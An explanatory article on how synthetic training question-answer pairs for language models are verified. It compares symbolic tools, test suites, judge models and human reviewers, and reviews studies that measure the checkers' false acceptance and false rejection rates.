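# Human review and automated checking of model-generated training data

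## What is being approved when a synthetic question-answer pair is accepted?

In a synthetic question-answer pair, a language model or a program wrote the question, the answer, or both. Developers use these pairs to train other language models, mostly because writing and checking good questions by hand is expensive. The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student. The teacher often also writes a reasoning trace (the steps that lead to the answer), and the student trains on that too.

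The practice is routine in training current models. For LLM-jp-4, a Japanese family of language models, the developers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to write new reasoning traces and final answers for existing prompts, then filtered them in three stages (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes large sets of synthetic questions and answers developed from the training portions of public datasets, with format checks, removal of duplicates and task-specific filters.

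People in the field usually call a question-answer pair "verified" once a reviewer or an automated check has accepted it. The word can mean that a program ran without error, that the answer is right, or that the pair is good for training the student model. Any one of these can be true without the others.

### One pair, from teacher to training set

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to produce fresh test questions for language models, though the same code can produce training data. One simple example starts from an existing problem with a known answer: Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, so how many remain? The teacher, GPT-5, writes a template with blanks for the names and numbers, a generator that fills the blanks, and an answer program that returns *n* − *k*, the number of apples Alice starts with minus the number she gives away. The generator must ensure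 that Alice doesn't give away more apples than she has and that the two names differ.

The code must then compile and run on sampled values, and the answer program must return 3 for the original 5 and 2. Suppose the generator now draws 41 and 17. The answer program returns 24, the template turns the numbers into a worded question, and a language model checks the result for contradictions and ambiguity. If nothing fails, the pair goes into the accepted set.

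If a proposal fails, the teacher receives the error and tries again, up to 20 times per original problem. On Beyond-AIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, this repair step raised the number of problems with a passing proposal from 63 on the first try to 89 by the twentieth. Harder variants, which change the calculation itself, have no known answer to compare with, so a judge model (a language model acting as the checker) has to tell the program's answer from slightly altered ones. The pipeline quarantines variants that fail this test, keeping them in a separate store of uncertain answers without using them.

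Other pipelines have much the same possible outcomes for a candidate. The one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accepts it, sends it back for a limited number of retries, or discards it. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) allows up to four targeted repairs for one kind of failure and a single rewrite for another. AI Engineer's *Synthetic data*, a guide for practitioners, recommends logging every outcome, including rejections, because they are evidence about the teacher and the filter.

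### Two kinds of training

What happens to the accepted pair depends on how the developers train the student.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student model to make the whole stored response more probable after the stored question, including the reasoning trace as well as the final number. The checker approves this stored data before training begins. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), for instance, a model's solution enters the fine-tuning set only after a judge model checks that it fits the question, contains no errors and is complete. The pipeline repeats each test several times and rejects the solution if any verdict is bad.

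Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works on responses that do not exist until training is under way. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe that used supervised fine-tuning first and verifiable rewards in its last stage. *ReSyn* (2026) lays out the loop. The training program picks a question, the student writes a group of responses to it, the checker scores each response 1 or 0, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. One common method, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, set out in full, compares each response with its own group:

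A = (r − mean) / (std + ε)

Here r is the response's score, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the student answers the apple question four times, twice with 24 and twice with 58 because it added instead of subtracting. The scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct responses therefore get about +1 and the wrong ones about −1. If all four were right or all four wrong, every value would be 0 and the question would contribute nothing to training that round.

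In this second kind of training, the checker scores fresh responses by comparing each one with a reference answer stored with the question. In *Loong* (2025), code computes the answers to synthetic questions in advance, and a checker later compares the student's attempts with them. If the stored question or reference answer contains a mistake, the checker can work flawlessly and still reward the wrong thing. For example, if the reference answer to the apple question were 58, the +1 and the −1 would change places.

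### Who or what can approve

The possible approvers differ mainly in what they have to go on.

| Approver | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|
| Calculator | The value of a numerical expression that someone has already set up |
| Algebra system | Whether two formulas are equal under the rules of algebra |
| Solver | Whether any values satisfy a list of constraints, and which ones |
| Test suite | What a program outputs on the particular inputs in the tests |
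| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes the theorem at its head |
| Judge model | The text of the question and the answer, with no exact rule behind the verdict |
| Person | The same text, plus knowledge of the subject and of what the data is for |

Symbolic tools, such as calculators, algebra systems, solvers and proof checkers, compute or prove by exact rules. A test suite also runs by exact rules, but only on the inputs its writer chose. None of these works directly on a question in words. Someone, nowadays usually the teacher, first has to turn the question into a formal statement, which can be an expression, a set of constraints, some tests or a theorem. In the apple example, the formal statement is the program that returns *n* − *k*.

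### Three claims inside one approval

To accept a pair for training is to assert three things at once:

- **Correctness:** the answer is right for the formal statement.
- **Fidelity:** the formal statement means the same as the worded question.
- **Training value:** training on the pair teaches the student what its developers intended.

A symbolic tool's verdict bears directly on correctness and on nothing else in this list.

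Even a proof checker, which is about as good on correctness as a checker can be, can accept a proof of the wrong problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined collections of problems written for Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Lean's core gives mathematical certainty that a proof establishes the formal statement, but no assurance that the statement matches the intended problem. In one of their examples, the Lean version of a textbook exercise about a finite-dimensional space leaves out "finite-dimensional", so Lean checks proofs of a different exercise.

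The same problem can arise with plain facts. *Evolve on Graph* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. A program builds a query, runs it and stores every answer, and a language model then puts the query into words. One query starts at Goodison Park, finds the team that plays there and returns the team's owner, so the question should be "Who is the owner of the team that plays at Goodison Park?" If the model had written "Who owns Goodison Park?" instead, the stored answer would still be right for the query but could be wrong for the question.

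Sun and colleagues know this and add a check on fidelity. The language model answers the worded question using only the facts it retrieved while writing that question, and the pair is kept only if the result exactly matches the stored answers. The test seems sensible, but it relies on a language model's reading of a sentence, so it is less exact than the query. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it rejects some faithful questions, but claim that it never accepts a question whose retrieved facts don't determine the answer. That claim looks too strong, since a model might remember the right names or guess them.

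Training value is a different sort of claim because inspecting the pair cannot settle it. In a mild case reported by Cheng and colleagues, human auditors found variants whose sampled numbers passed every automatic check but removed the intended difficulty. Such a problem can still have a correct answer. In worse cases, data with only correct answers teaches the student something nobody wanted.

Showing that synthetic question-answer pairs are useful for training requires training a model on them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports an experiment in which an unfinished model was trained further on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) with synthetic questions added. The model scored 41.9 instead of 30.8 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while its average mathematics score stayed the same. This is evidence about the dataset as a whole, and only for the abilities tested. The paper also describes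 the data as "benchmark-oriented", so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that style of question.

Many questions, such as whether a summary is good or advice is sound, have no formal statement. A judge model or a person then reads the question directly and assesses correctness and fidelity in a single judgement, no part of which is exact.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can approve a wrong item, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit in which people reviewed a sample of 200 cases. Their final verdict was that 100 were valid and 100 were not. The checker rejected 2 of the valid cases and accepted 2 of the invalid ones, so its false rejection and false acceptance rates were both 2%.

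The 2% false acceptance rate is the share of wrong pairs that the checker accepts, not the share of accepted pairs that are wrong. The second share also depends on how often the teacher was wrong. Take 1,000 pairs and assume that the checker still accepts 98% of correct pairs and 2% of wrong ones. If the teacher got 900 right, the checker accepts 882 correct pairs and 2 wrong ones, so about 0.2% of the accepted pairs are wrong. If the questions are so hard that the teacher got only 100 right, the same checker accepts 98 correct pairs and 18 wrong ones, so about 15.5% of the accepted pairs are wrong.

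Reducing one of the two errors can also increase the other. Cheng and colleagues calibrated their judge model on 50 items, with five trials per item. Requiring four correct verdicts out of five gave one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five removed the false acceptance but raised the false rejections to fourteen.

A checker can also fail by returning no verdict, because the program crashes, runs out of time or cannot read the answer. Coverage is the share of items on which a checker returns a verdict. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave several answer checkers correct answers rewritten in equivalent form. One checker, which tries a comparison of text, then of numbers, then of algebra, had 87.3% coverage and accepted every answer it judged. A simpler text comparison had full coverage but wrongly rejected 4.8% of the answers. The first needs better parsing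 and the second needs better matching, but a single error figure would hide that difference. Xin also points out that a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false acceptance rate of zero.

### What a verdict costs

The case for automatic checkers is strong where they apply. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that a program returns the same score every time, immediately and at almost no cost. Cheng and colleagues turned 1,319 grade-school problems into templates with answer programs for about 100 dollars, or roughly 8 cents each. Each run of a program then produces a new question with its answer. Competition problems cost about 11 dollars each to convert.

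In their human audit, six auditors with doctorates in technical fields solved items from scratch without seeing the code, and a senior auditor settled the cases where an auditor's answer differed from the program's. Human annotation for knowledge graphs requires experts who know how the particular graph is organised, and Sun and colleagues note that the work starts over with every new graph.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. In the 200-case audit above, the two reviewers at first disagreed on 8 cases, so one of the two was wrong each time, while the checker differed from their final verdict on 4. Gupta and Joshi cite faults in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a hand-written set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, for which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions.

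An automated checker works only on tasks that a program can check, and it finds only the faults it was designed to find. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a human review of 150 tasks chosen at random from a synthetic programming set that had already been through automatic verification. The reviewers judged 10% of the tasks poorly defined and 12.7% of the approved solutions wrong. The expected outputs in the tests were wrong at the same rate, and 94% of those errors occurred because the pipeline had produced tests with empty expected outputs for one type of task. A program can detect that pattern, and the developers added a filter for it after the reviewers found it.

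## How does a symbolic tool check an answer?

Symbolic tools can check an answer in several ways, which differ in what they establish. For example, suppose the question is: "Pens cost 3 and notebooks cost 5. Ana buys 9 items for 31. How many notebooks does she buy?" The teacher's answer is 2.

With p for the number of pens and n for the number of notebooks, the formal statement is:

- p + n = 9
- 3p + 5n = 31
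- p and n are whole numbers, and neither is negative

The question doesn't state the last condition. Human readers assume it because notebooks are sold whole, but a tool needs it stated explicitly.

### Recomputing the answer and putting it back

If all 9 items were pens, they would cost 27, and replacing a pen with a notebook adds 2 to the total. So the number of notebooks is (31 − 27) / 2, which a calculator evaluates to 2. The calculator checks the arithmetic, but not whether the expression is right. If the teacher had forgotten to divide by 2, the calculator would have returned 4 without flagging an error.

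A solver can recompute an answer from the problem's conditions. In *SMART* (2025), a system for testing mathematical ability, a language model translates an existing problem into formal constraints. Z3, a widely used solver, computes the result, and the pipeline compares it with the known answer, repeating the translation until the two agree. A correct translation should give the right answer, but a wrong one can also give it by coincidence. For example, if the known answer is 2, a wrong translation that computes 31 − 27 − 2 would still pass. Each retry adds another chance of this happening.

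Substitution can check an answer regardless of how it was found. If Ana bought 2 notebooks, she bought 7 pens, and 7 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 31, so the answer fits the conditions. This works well for puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses sudoku grids with 12 missing cells, and any completed grid that obeys the rules counts as correct, even if there is more than one.

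Ana's question, however, is meant to have only one answer. Without the "9 items" condition, she buys pens and notebooks for 31, and the answer 2 still passes substitution, with 7 pens. But 5 notebooks and 2 pens also cost 31, so the question is now ill-posed, and substituting 2 doesn't reveal this. If the pipeline stores 2 as the reference answer, a student model that answers 5 during reinforcement learning scores 0 for an equally good answer.

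### Comparing two formulas

Some questions have a formula as their answer. If Ana buys N items for a total of T, she buys (T − 3N) / 2 notebooks. A student might write the equivalent formula T/2 − 1.5N, but comparing the text alone would reject it.

An algebra system can check whether two formulas are equal by subtracting one from the other and trying to simplify the difference to zero. This helps because a simple equality test often compares only the formulas' form. *Gotchas and Pitfalls*, in the documentation for the free algebra system SymPy, warns that the double equals sign treats (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 as different, even though their difference simplifies to 0. MathWorks documents the same problem in MATLAB, where tan(x) and sin(x)/cos(x) compare as unequal until someone rewrites the tangent. A more thorough MATLAB test accepts x + 1 and (x² + 2x + 1)/(x + 1) as equal, although the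 second expression has no value at x = −1. Whether a student should get credit for the second expression depends on the question.

For formulas like Ana's, expanding and collecting like terms always shows whether two formulas are equal, but no procedure can do this in every case when the formulas contain a rich enough mix of functions. Richard F. (2018) wrote on the mailing list of Maxima, another algebra system, that testing whether a difference is zero is undecidable in general, though often easy in restricted domains.

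A symbolic tool may run for a long time or stop without an answer. Chris Smith (2012), in the SymPy thread *what does Equal and == do in sympy*, warned that one of SymPy's equality tests may take a while and then return neither true nor false for an expression that is zero. Wolfram gives an example built from logarithms and a sine where its standard equality test can't establish that two values are equal. A looser test returns "true" with a message that it has not rigorously established that their difference is zero.

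Another fallback is to substitute numbers into both formulas. They are different if they give clearly different values at any point, but matching values may only mean that they agree at that point. For Ana's 9 items and total of 31, the wrong formula T − 3N − 2 gives 2, and so does the right one. For the same 9 items and a total of 33, the right formula gives 3 and the wrong one gives 4. Testing many random points makes a coincidence unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

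The designer of an answer checker has to decide what to do when the algebra system can't determine whether an answer is correct. Counting the answer as wrong penalizes some students who answered correctly, and counting it as right lets some errors through. Setting it aside avoids both problems, but fewer answers get graded.

### Asking whether any other answer is possible

A solver reports "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds values that meet every constraint and "unsat" if it establishes that there are none. To find out whether 2 is the only answer, a developer adds the condition that the answer is *not* 2 and asks for a solution. In SMT-LIB, a standard input language for such solvers, Ana's question looks like this:

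```
(declare-const pens Int)
(declare-const notebooks Int)
(assert (>= pens 0))
(assert (>= notebooks 0))
(assert (= (+ pens notebooks) 9))
(assert (= (+ (* 3 pens) (* 5 notebooks)) 31))
(check-sat)
(assert (not (= notebooks 2)))
(check-sat)
```

Each operator comes before its inputs, so `(+ pens notebooks)` means pens plus notebooks. The first `check-sat` returns "sat" because 7 pens and 2 notebooks meet the conditions. After the line that rules out 2 notebooks, the second returns "unsat", which means no other answer is possible. If the developer deletes the line about 9 items, the second check returns "sat", and the solver can give 5 notebooks as another answer.

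Restoring the 9-item condition and changing the total to 30 leaves the problem with no solution. Nine pens cost 27 and replacing a pen with a notebook adds 2, so the bill is always odd and Ana can't spend 30. The check that forbids 2 still returns "unsat", which earlier meant that 2 was the only answer. Now it would also return "unsat" for a claimed answer of 4 or 700, because nothing meets the conditions.

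The solver must therefore show first that the conditions can be met. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, build this into their definition of what it takes for a claim to follow. With C for the conditions and c for the claim, they require:

SAT(C) = true and SAT(C ∧ ¬c) = false

In words, the conditions can all be true, but not when the claim is false. Another test combines the conditions with the claim to distinguish a wrong answer from one that is merely possible. The tests give the following results for Ana.

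| Question and claimed answer | Conditions alone | With the claim | With the claim denied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 items for 31; 2 notebooks | sat | sat | unsat | 2 is the only answer |
| 9 items for 31; 3 notebooks | sat | unsat | sat | 3 is wrong |
| Number of items not given, total 31; 2 notebooks | sat | sat | sat | 2 is one of several answers |
| 9 items for 30; 2 notebooks | unsat | unsat | unsat | No answer exists |

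A solver can also return "unknown", run out of time or stop at a syntax error. Ganguly and colleagues treat all of these as unresolved. A complete method exists for constraints like Ana's, which only add unknowns and multiply them by fixed numbers, though a large set may still take too long. If the constraints multiply whole-number unknowns by each other, no method works for every case.

*SAT-RL* (2026) pairs worded puzzle templates with solver programs and removes the instances that time out, leaving 1,399 for supervised fine-tuning. Harder puzzles probably time out more often, in which case this filter also makes the dataset easier.

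A solver call can run correctly without helping to check the answer. For example, Z3 will return "satisfiable" for 1 = 1, whatever the problem is. So when Ganguly and colleagues collected examples of a teacher model using Z3, they kept an example for fine-tuning only if it reached the right answer and included at least one call that ran, returned a real verdict, was not trivial and drew on the content of the problem.

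### Running code against tests

Suppose the question asks for a program that takes the number of items, N, and the total, T, and returns the number of notebooks. One test might check that 9 items and a total of 31 give 2. An incorrect program that returns T − 3N − 2 would pass that test. A second test, that 9 items and a total of 33 give 3, would catch the error. A test with a total of 30 would also be useful, but only if the question specifies what the program should return when no purchase matches the total.

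Code can also search through every possibility. Ana must have bought between 0 and 9 notebooks, so a short program can try all ten numbers and print those that bring the bill to 31. It prints only 2, which shows that the problem has exactly one answer. For a total of 30, it prints nothing. This method needs no solver, but it's practical only when there are few possibilities.

*Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) extends the method of running the answer beyond programs. Its library contains 50 procedural generators, which are programs that produce fresh problems on demand. To score a response, the library tests programs, carries out plans to see whether they reach their goal and compiles proofs. It must also handle timeouts, malformed input and tools whose behaviour changes between versions. Sileo and colleagues fix the tool versions, isolate the code they run and record checker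 failures separately from wrong answers, so that a crash in the checker is not counted as the student's mistake.

### Checking a proof in Lean

In Lean, the claim about Ana becomes a theorem:

```
theorem ana (pens notebooks : Nat)
    (items : pens + notebooks = 9)
    (cost : 3 * pens + 5 * notebooks = 31) :
    notebooks = 2 := by omega
```

`Nat` means a whole number from 0 upwards. The two named conditions are the number of items and the cost, and the conclusion is that there are 2 notebooks. The last word, `omega`, calls a built-in procedure that constructs proofs for this kind of arithmetic. A person might instead multiply the first condition by 3 to get 3p + 3n = 27, subtract that from the second to get 2n = 4, and divide. Lean's core checks each step of the proof, whether a person or a program wrote it.

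The theorem proves that no answer other than 2 is possible. Lean would accept the same theorem with a total of 30, since anything follows from contradictory conditions. A second, very short theorem can rule out such a contradiction by showing that 7 pens and 2 notebooks meet the conditions.

Lean can reject a flawed proof of a true theorem, so developers generate many attempts. For *EvolProver* (2025), two existing theorem-proving models wrote 50 candidate proofs per statement, and only those that Lean accepted went into training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses whether Lean accepts a proof as the reward in reinforcement learning, with 8 attempts at each problem in every round.

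If every attempt at a proof fails, the problem may be hard or impossible. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 problems from a collection that software had translated into Lean. Because such translations can be unprovable, they used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to filter out the impossible ones, which left 3,323. An inexact judge had therefore removed about a third of the problems before the exact checker was used on any of them. The researchers also gave a score of 0 to every proof that used the Lean command `try`, because the model being trained often got stuck in infinite loops with it. Some of those proofs may well have been correct, but the researchers accepted the risk of false rejections to keep the training running.

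### Building the question around its answer

All these checks can come after a model has written a question and an answer, but a developer can also start from the formal side. For example, a program picks 7 pens and 2 notebooks, calculates that this makes 9 items and a total of 31, and puts those two numbers into a template. The answer is then correct for the formal statement, and the problem is sure to have a solution because the program started from one. If the program drew the total at random, it could get 30, which no purchase of 9 items would match.

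A template doesn't guarantee that a question has only one answer, however. If the template leaves out the number of items, the same purchase produces the question with two answers. The solver's second check is still necessary unless the developer has shown that every question from the template has one answer.

*Neuro-Symbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large-scale version of this approach. One problem is about a sandbox with a perimeter of 30 feet that is twice as long as it is wide. The pipeline translates the problem into SMT-LIB, then changes the length to 12 feet more than twice the width. A solver computes the new width, 1 foot, and GPT-4 turns the constraints back into a word problem, now about a garden.

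A careless change could make a problem unsolvable, much like changing Ana's total to 30. Li and colleagues add extra unknowns to the altered equations and have the solver find values for them that keep the problem solvable. The results can be odd to read even when the arithmetic works. In one, a rectangle has a perimeter of 30 units, but "due to a mistake in measurement" the actual perimeter follows a different formula.

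The step from formulas back to words is the weak point. To test it, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the worded problems and compared its answers with the solver's. The answers agreed 75.6% of the time with a basic instruction and 97.1% with the best combination of prompting techniques. Some of the disagreements must be GPT-4's own mistakes, so Li and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds on how often the wording is faithful to the formulas. The pipeline generated 860,000 problems. For some competition problems that the solvers could not handle, GPT-4 rephrased the original and the pipeline did not check the solution.

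Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) used templates instead of a model to word the puzzles in *PuzzleClone*. They encoded 86 puzzles by hand, writing sentence templates and matching constraint formulas for each. A program varies the numbers and constraints, and Z3 or a purpose-built solver computes each answer. After removing duplicates, they had 83,657 puzzles. They tested each encoding on the original puzzle's values, as Cheng and colleagues did in *VeRA*. This is a sensible test, but an encoding that passes on one set of numbers may still be wrong for others, as the formula T − 3N − 2 shows.

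Another method reverses an existing problem. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hide one number in a problem, supply the original answer as a fact and ask for the hidden number. Ana's question could become "Pens cost 3, and Ana buys 9 items for 31. If 2 of them are notebooks, what does a notebook cost?" The answer has to be 5 because that was the price in the original problem.

But suppose she had bought 9 pens for 27 and no notebooks. If the notebook price were then hidden, any price would be a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues check for this by having a language model attempt each reversed problem. The model can report that the problem has no unique answer or that its text gives the answer away. If the model returns an answer, a rule-based program compares it with the hidden number. The hidden number is known to be an answer because of how the problem was built, but the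 check that it is the only answer relies on the language model's judgment.

Theorem provers can generate training data without language models. Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, start with axioms from a public library and run a prover called E, which derives consequences until it reaches a time limit, with no particular theorem to prove. Most of these consequences are trivial or unwieldy, so another program scores how interesting they are. The pipeline then removes, adds or swaps some of a theorem's premises, and a different prover, Vampire, checks whether the theorem still follows. Quesnel and Sileo claim complete confidence in the answers "up to Vampire timeouts", since a prover that runs out of time has not shown that a theorem fails to follow.

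The same idea works inside Lean. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) presents LeanNavigator, which produced 4.7 million theorems with proofs by exploring the steps that Lean's own proof commands allow. Both systems keep the question in symbols, which avoids wording errors but gives the student no practice in turning word problems into equations.

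*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to many subjects, from arithmetic to graph theory and games, with over 100 generators that each have a matching checker. Such libraries still contain ordinary programming errors. Sileo and colleagues audited several and found, among other faults, a puzzle generator in the SynLogic library whose displayed constraints can contradict its stored solution.

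Building a question from its answer is more reliable where it's possible, because the pipeline doesn't have to infer the formal statement behind a finished question. But it produces a narrower range of questions, because someone has to write every generator. PuzzleClone's 83,657 puzzles, for example, are variations on 86. A teacher model can write about almost anything, but the checker then has to handle whatever it writes.

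### What makes a question checkable

Developers can make answers easier to check by restricting what the teacher model may ask. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes questions, tries them on a weaker and a stronger model, and revises them. The system's instructions require each scientific question to ask exactly one thing and have an answer that fits in a single sentence. The answer should not be a bare whole number, which is too easy to guess, or a decimal that could differ through rounding. Exact formulas, names and short phrases are better.

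Ana's question breaks one of these rules because its answer is a whole number between 0 and 9. A student that guesses at random would be right one time in ten, and reinforcement learning would reward the correct guesses. The general version, whose answer is (T − 3N) / 2, passes. Asking for the number of both pens and notebooks would break the rule about asking one thing.

The right rules also depend on the checker. In *Autodata*, a judge model compares the student's answer with the reference answer, which it does more reliably when answers are short and unambiguous. A program can compare whole numbers perfectly, and some pipelines prefer them. *Hermes* (2026), which joins existing problems into longer ones, first drops malformed problems and those whose answer is a list or group of values. For most of its problem types, it can use only the 682 of the remaining 903 problems that have non-negative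 whole-number answers. The two sets of rules treat whole numbers in opposite ways because one guards against guessing and the other makes answers easy to compare and reuse.

*Autodata* relies on agreement with models' answers to check that a reference answer is right, since its format rules don't establish this. It accepts a scientific question only if the stronger model matches the reference answer in at least three of four attempts and the weaker model in at most one. This is decent evidence, but models can share a mistake, and the system uses no symbolic solver to rule out other answers.

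A problem needs a single correct answer only when the checker compares responses with a stored one. A sudoku checker can instead apply the rules to whatever grid it receives. Sileo and colleagues use both approaches. For fine-tuning, they store one standard form of the answer, such as a set in alphabetical order, so that the student doesn't have to learn an arbitrary choice. When scoring responses, they accept any valid form.

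Rules like *Autodata*'s exclude questions with several parts, long derivations in which the steps matter most, and requests to explain, design or advise. They also allow few proofs. When a language model sorted 687 of *Autodata*'s scientific questions by type, only 4 asked for a proof or a formal justification, while 167 asked for a derivation ending in a formula. The source material may partly explain this imbalance, since the system started from an existing collection of problems whose answers are mathematical objects.

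For open-ended questions about computer science research, Kulikov and colleagues instead have the teacher write a rubric of 10 to 15 weighted criteria, and a judge model scores each response against it. Legal questions get 15 to 25 criteria. Rubrics allow questions that the short-answer rules exclude, but the checking is no longer exact, and the teacher can still focus on whatever is easiest to specify. Kulikov and colleagues found that some of the computer science questions and rubrics depended too heavily on particular experimental numbers from the source paper, instead of testing reasoning that would apply elsewhere.

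## How often do automatic checkers get it wrong?

Measured error rates for automatic checkers range from almost zero to about half. The checkers differ, but some of the spread arises because researchers divide their error counts by different totals. They can report the same number of false rejections as a share of all correct answers, all rejected answers or all answers, and these percentages can differ widely.

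Most of these studies also assume that the stored reference answer is right and test only how well the checker compares a response with it.

### Rules that compare answers

In mathematical training, the usual checker is a program that takes the final answer from a response, tidies it and compares it with the reference answer. Xin audited four of these programs without human grading. The audit used 43 transformations to rewrite 4,990 reference answers, including 2,000 that Xin generated to cover rarer forms such as sets and intervals. Some transformations, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into an equal decimal, keep the meaning, so rejecting the rewritten answer is certainly a mistake. Others, such as adding 1, change the meaning, so accepting the rewritten answer is certainly a mistake. The four programs produced 307,420 verdicts in all.

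Two of the four are settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library. One reads LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for formulas, and the other reads plain expressions.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers given any verdict | Largest group of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after tidying | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
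| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. The choice of setting can therefore matter as much as the choice of library, and a developer who reports only the library's name leaves the setting out.

Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematics. In a typical failure, a checker accepts an expression but rejects it when a full stop is added. This conclusion holds for Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, which rejected 37.2% of whitespace and punctuation changes and only about 3% of everything else. It is weaker for the text comparison, which rejected 4.4% of whitespace and punctuation changes, against 35.1% of rewritten square roots and 25.4% of changes between fractions and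 decimals. Whitespace and punctuation changes made up about half of the tests, so they would cause about half of a checker's failures even if it handled every kind of change equally badly.

The checker that compares answers as text, then as numbers, then algebraically never rejected an equivalent answer in the audit, but it returned no verdict on any that were sets or unreduced fractions. A pipeline can send answers without a verdict to another checker, but it can't tell a false rejection from a correct one.

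The same checker also made a systematic kind of false acceptance. Its numerical step treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 1 part in 10,000. Some tolerance is useful, because it lets 0.33333 match 1/3. But this tolerance is relative, so it grows with the answer:

- For a reference answer of 500, it allows a difference of 0.05, and 501 fails.
- For 10,000, it allows a difference of 1, and 10,001 passes.
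- For 200,000, it allows a difference of 20.

Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. One of the four checkers rejected all 1,081 whose reference answer was below 10,000 but accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more. The other three rejected every answer. The first checker's overall false acceptance rate of 16% is therefore the share of reference answers in the test that were 10,000 or more. It would make no such errors on a dataset whose answers are all below 1,000, and many on one full of counting problems with large answers. Comparing whole numbers exactly would fix this, and the checker could keep its tolerance for decimals.

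These percentages don't estimate how often a checker fails in training, since models don't produce all the rewritten forms equally often, as Xin acknowledges. The ranking also depends on the mix of answers. Xin says it holds when the generated reference answers are left out, but the top two checkers then swap places, with the checker that ends in algebra at 88.3% and the text comparison at 87.8%.

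### The same rules on real responses

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on answers written by models. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets and collected 8,000 responses. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference answer. On 1,000 of the responses, its labels agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

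They report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On responses from a strong reasoning model, all three checkers had precision above 99%. Recall averaged 86%, so the checkers rejected about one correct answer in seven. On the most difficult dataset, recall fell to 78%. On a collection of general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

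Rule-based checkers have trouble with equivalences that depend on context, such as 0.5π and 90° in geometry, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers' recall was lower on answers from stronger models. They attribute this to the questions that only stronger models can solve, which tend to have more complicated answers. If so, a checker that works well at the start of training can get worse as the student improves.

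Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, instead studied responses that a checker had rejected. They had a model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and kept the 226,000 that contained a properly marked final answer but failed a widely used rule-based checker. Two judge models then re-examined these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. This supports 87,000 as a minimum for the number of false rejections, and there may be more among the responses on which the judges disagreed.

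In *TinyV*, 38.5% of the answers the automatic checker rejected were correct. The abstract wrongly describes this as over 38% of model-generated responses. The model wrote more than a million responses, and less than 9% of them were false rejections. The 38.5% figure can help someone decide whether to re-examine rejected answers, but it isn't the chance that a correct answer will be rejected.

Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of errors was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. This differs from Xin's result because Xin's transformations make small changes to a bare answer, while a model may wrap its answer in a sentence.

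### Tests written by a model

For programming data, the teacher model often writes both the solution and the tests, and a faulty test can reject a correct solution. Human review in *X-Coder* found that 12.7% of the solutions its pipeline approved were wrong. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, also examined the solutions that model-written tests reject.

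They took 300 Python samples from their own pipeline, 200 that had passed the model's tests and 100 that had failed. The model had written these tests, the simplest in the study, from the problem description alone. Junior programmers assessed the tests and added their own for edge cases and error handling. Two senior programmers then reviewed and extended that work.

Of the samples that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed the junior programmers' tests. With only 100 such samples, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The result is fairly strong evidence that the pipeline was discarding many good solutions, although a solution can pass the new tests and still be wrong.

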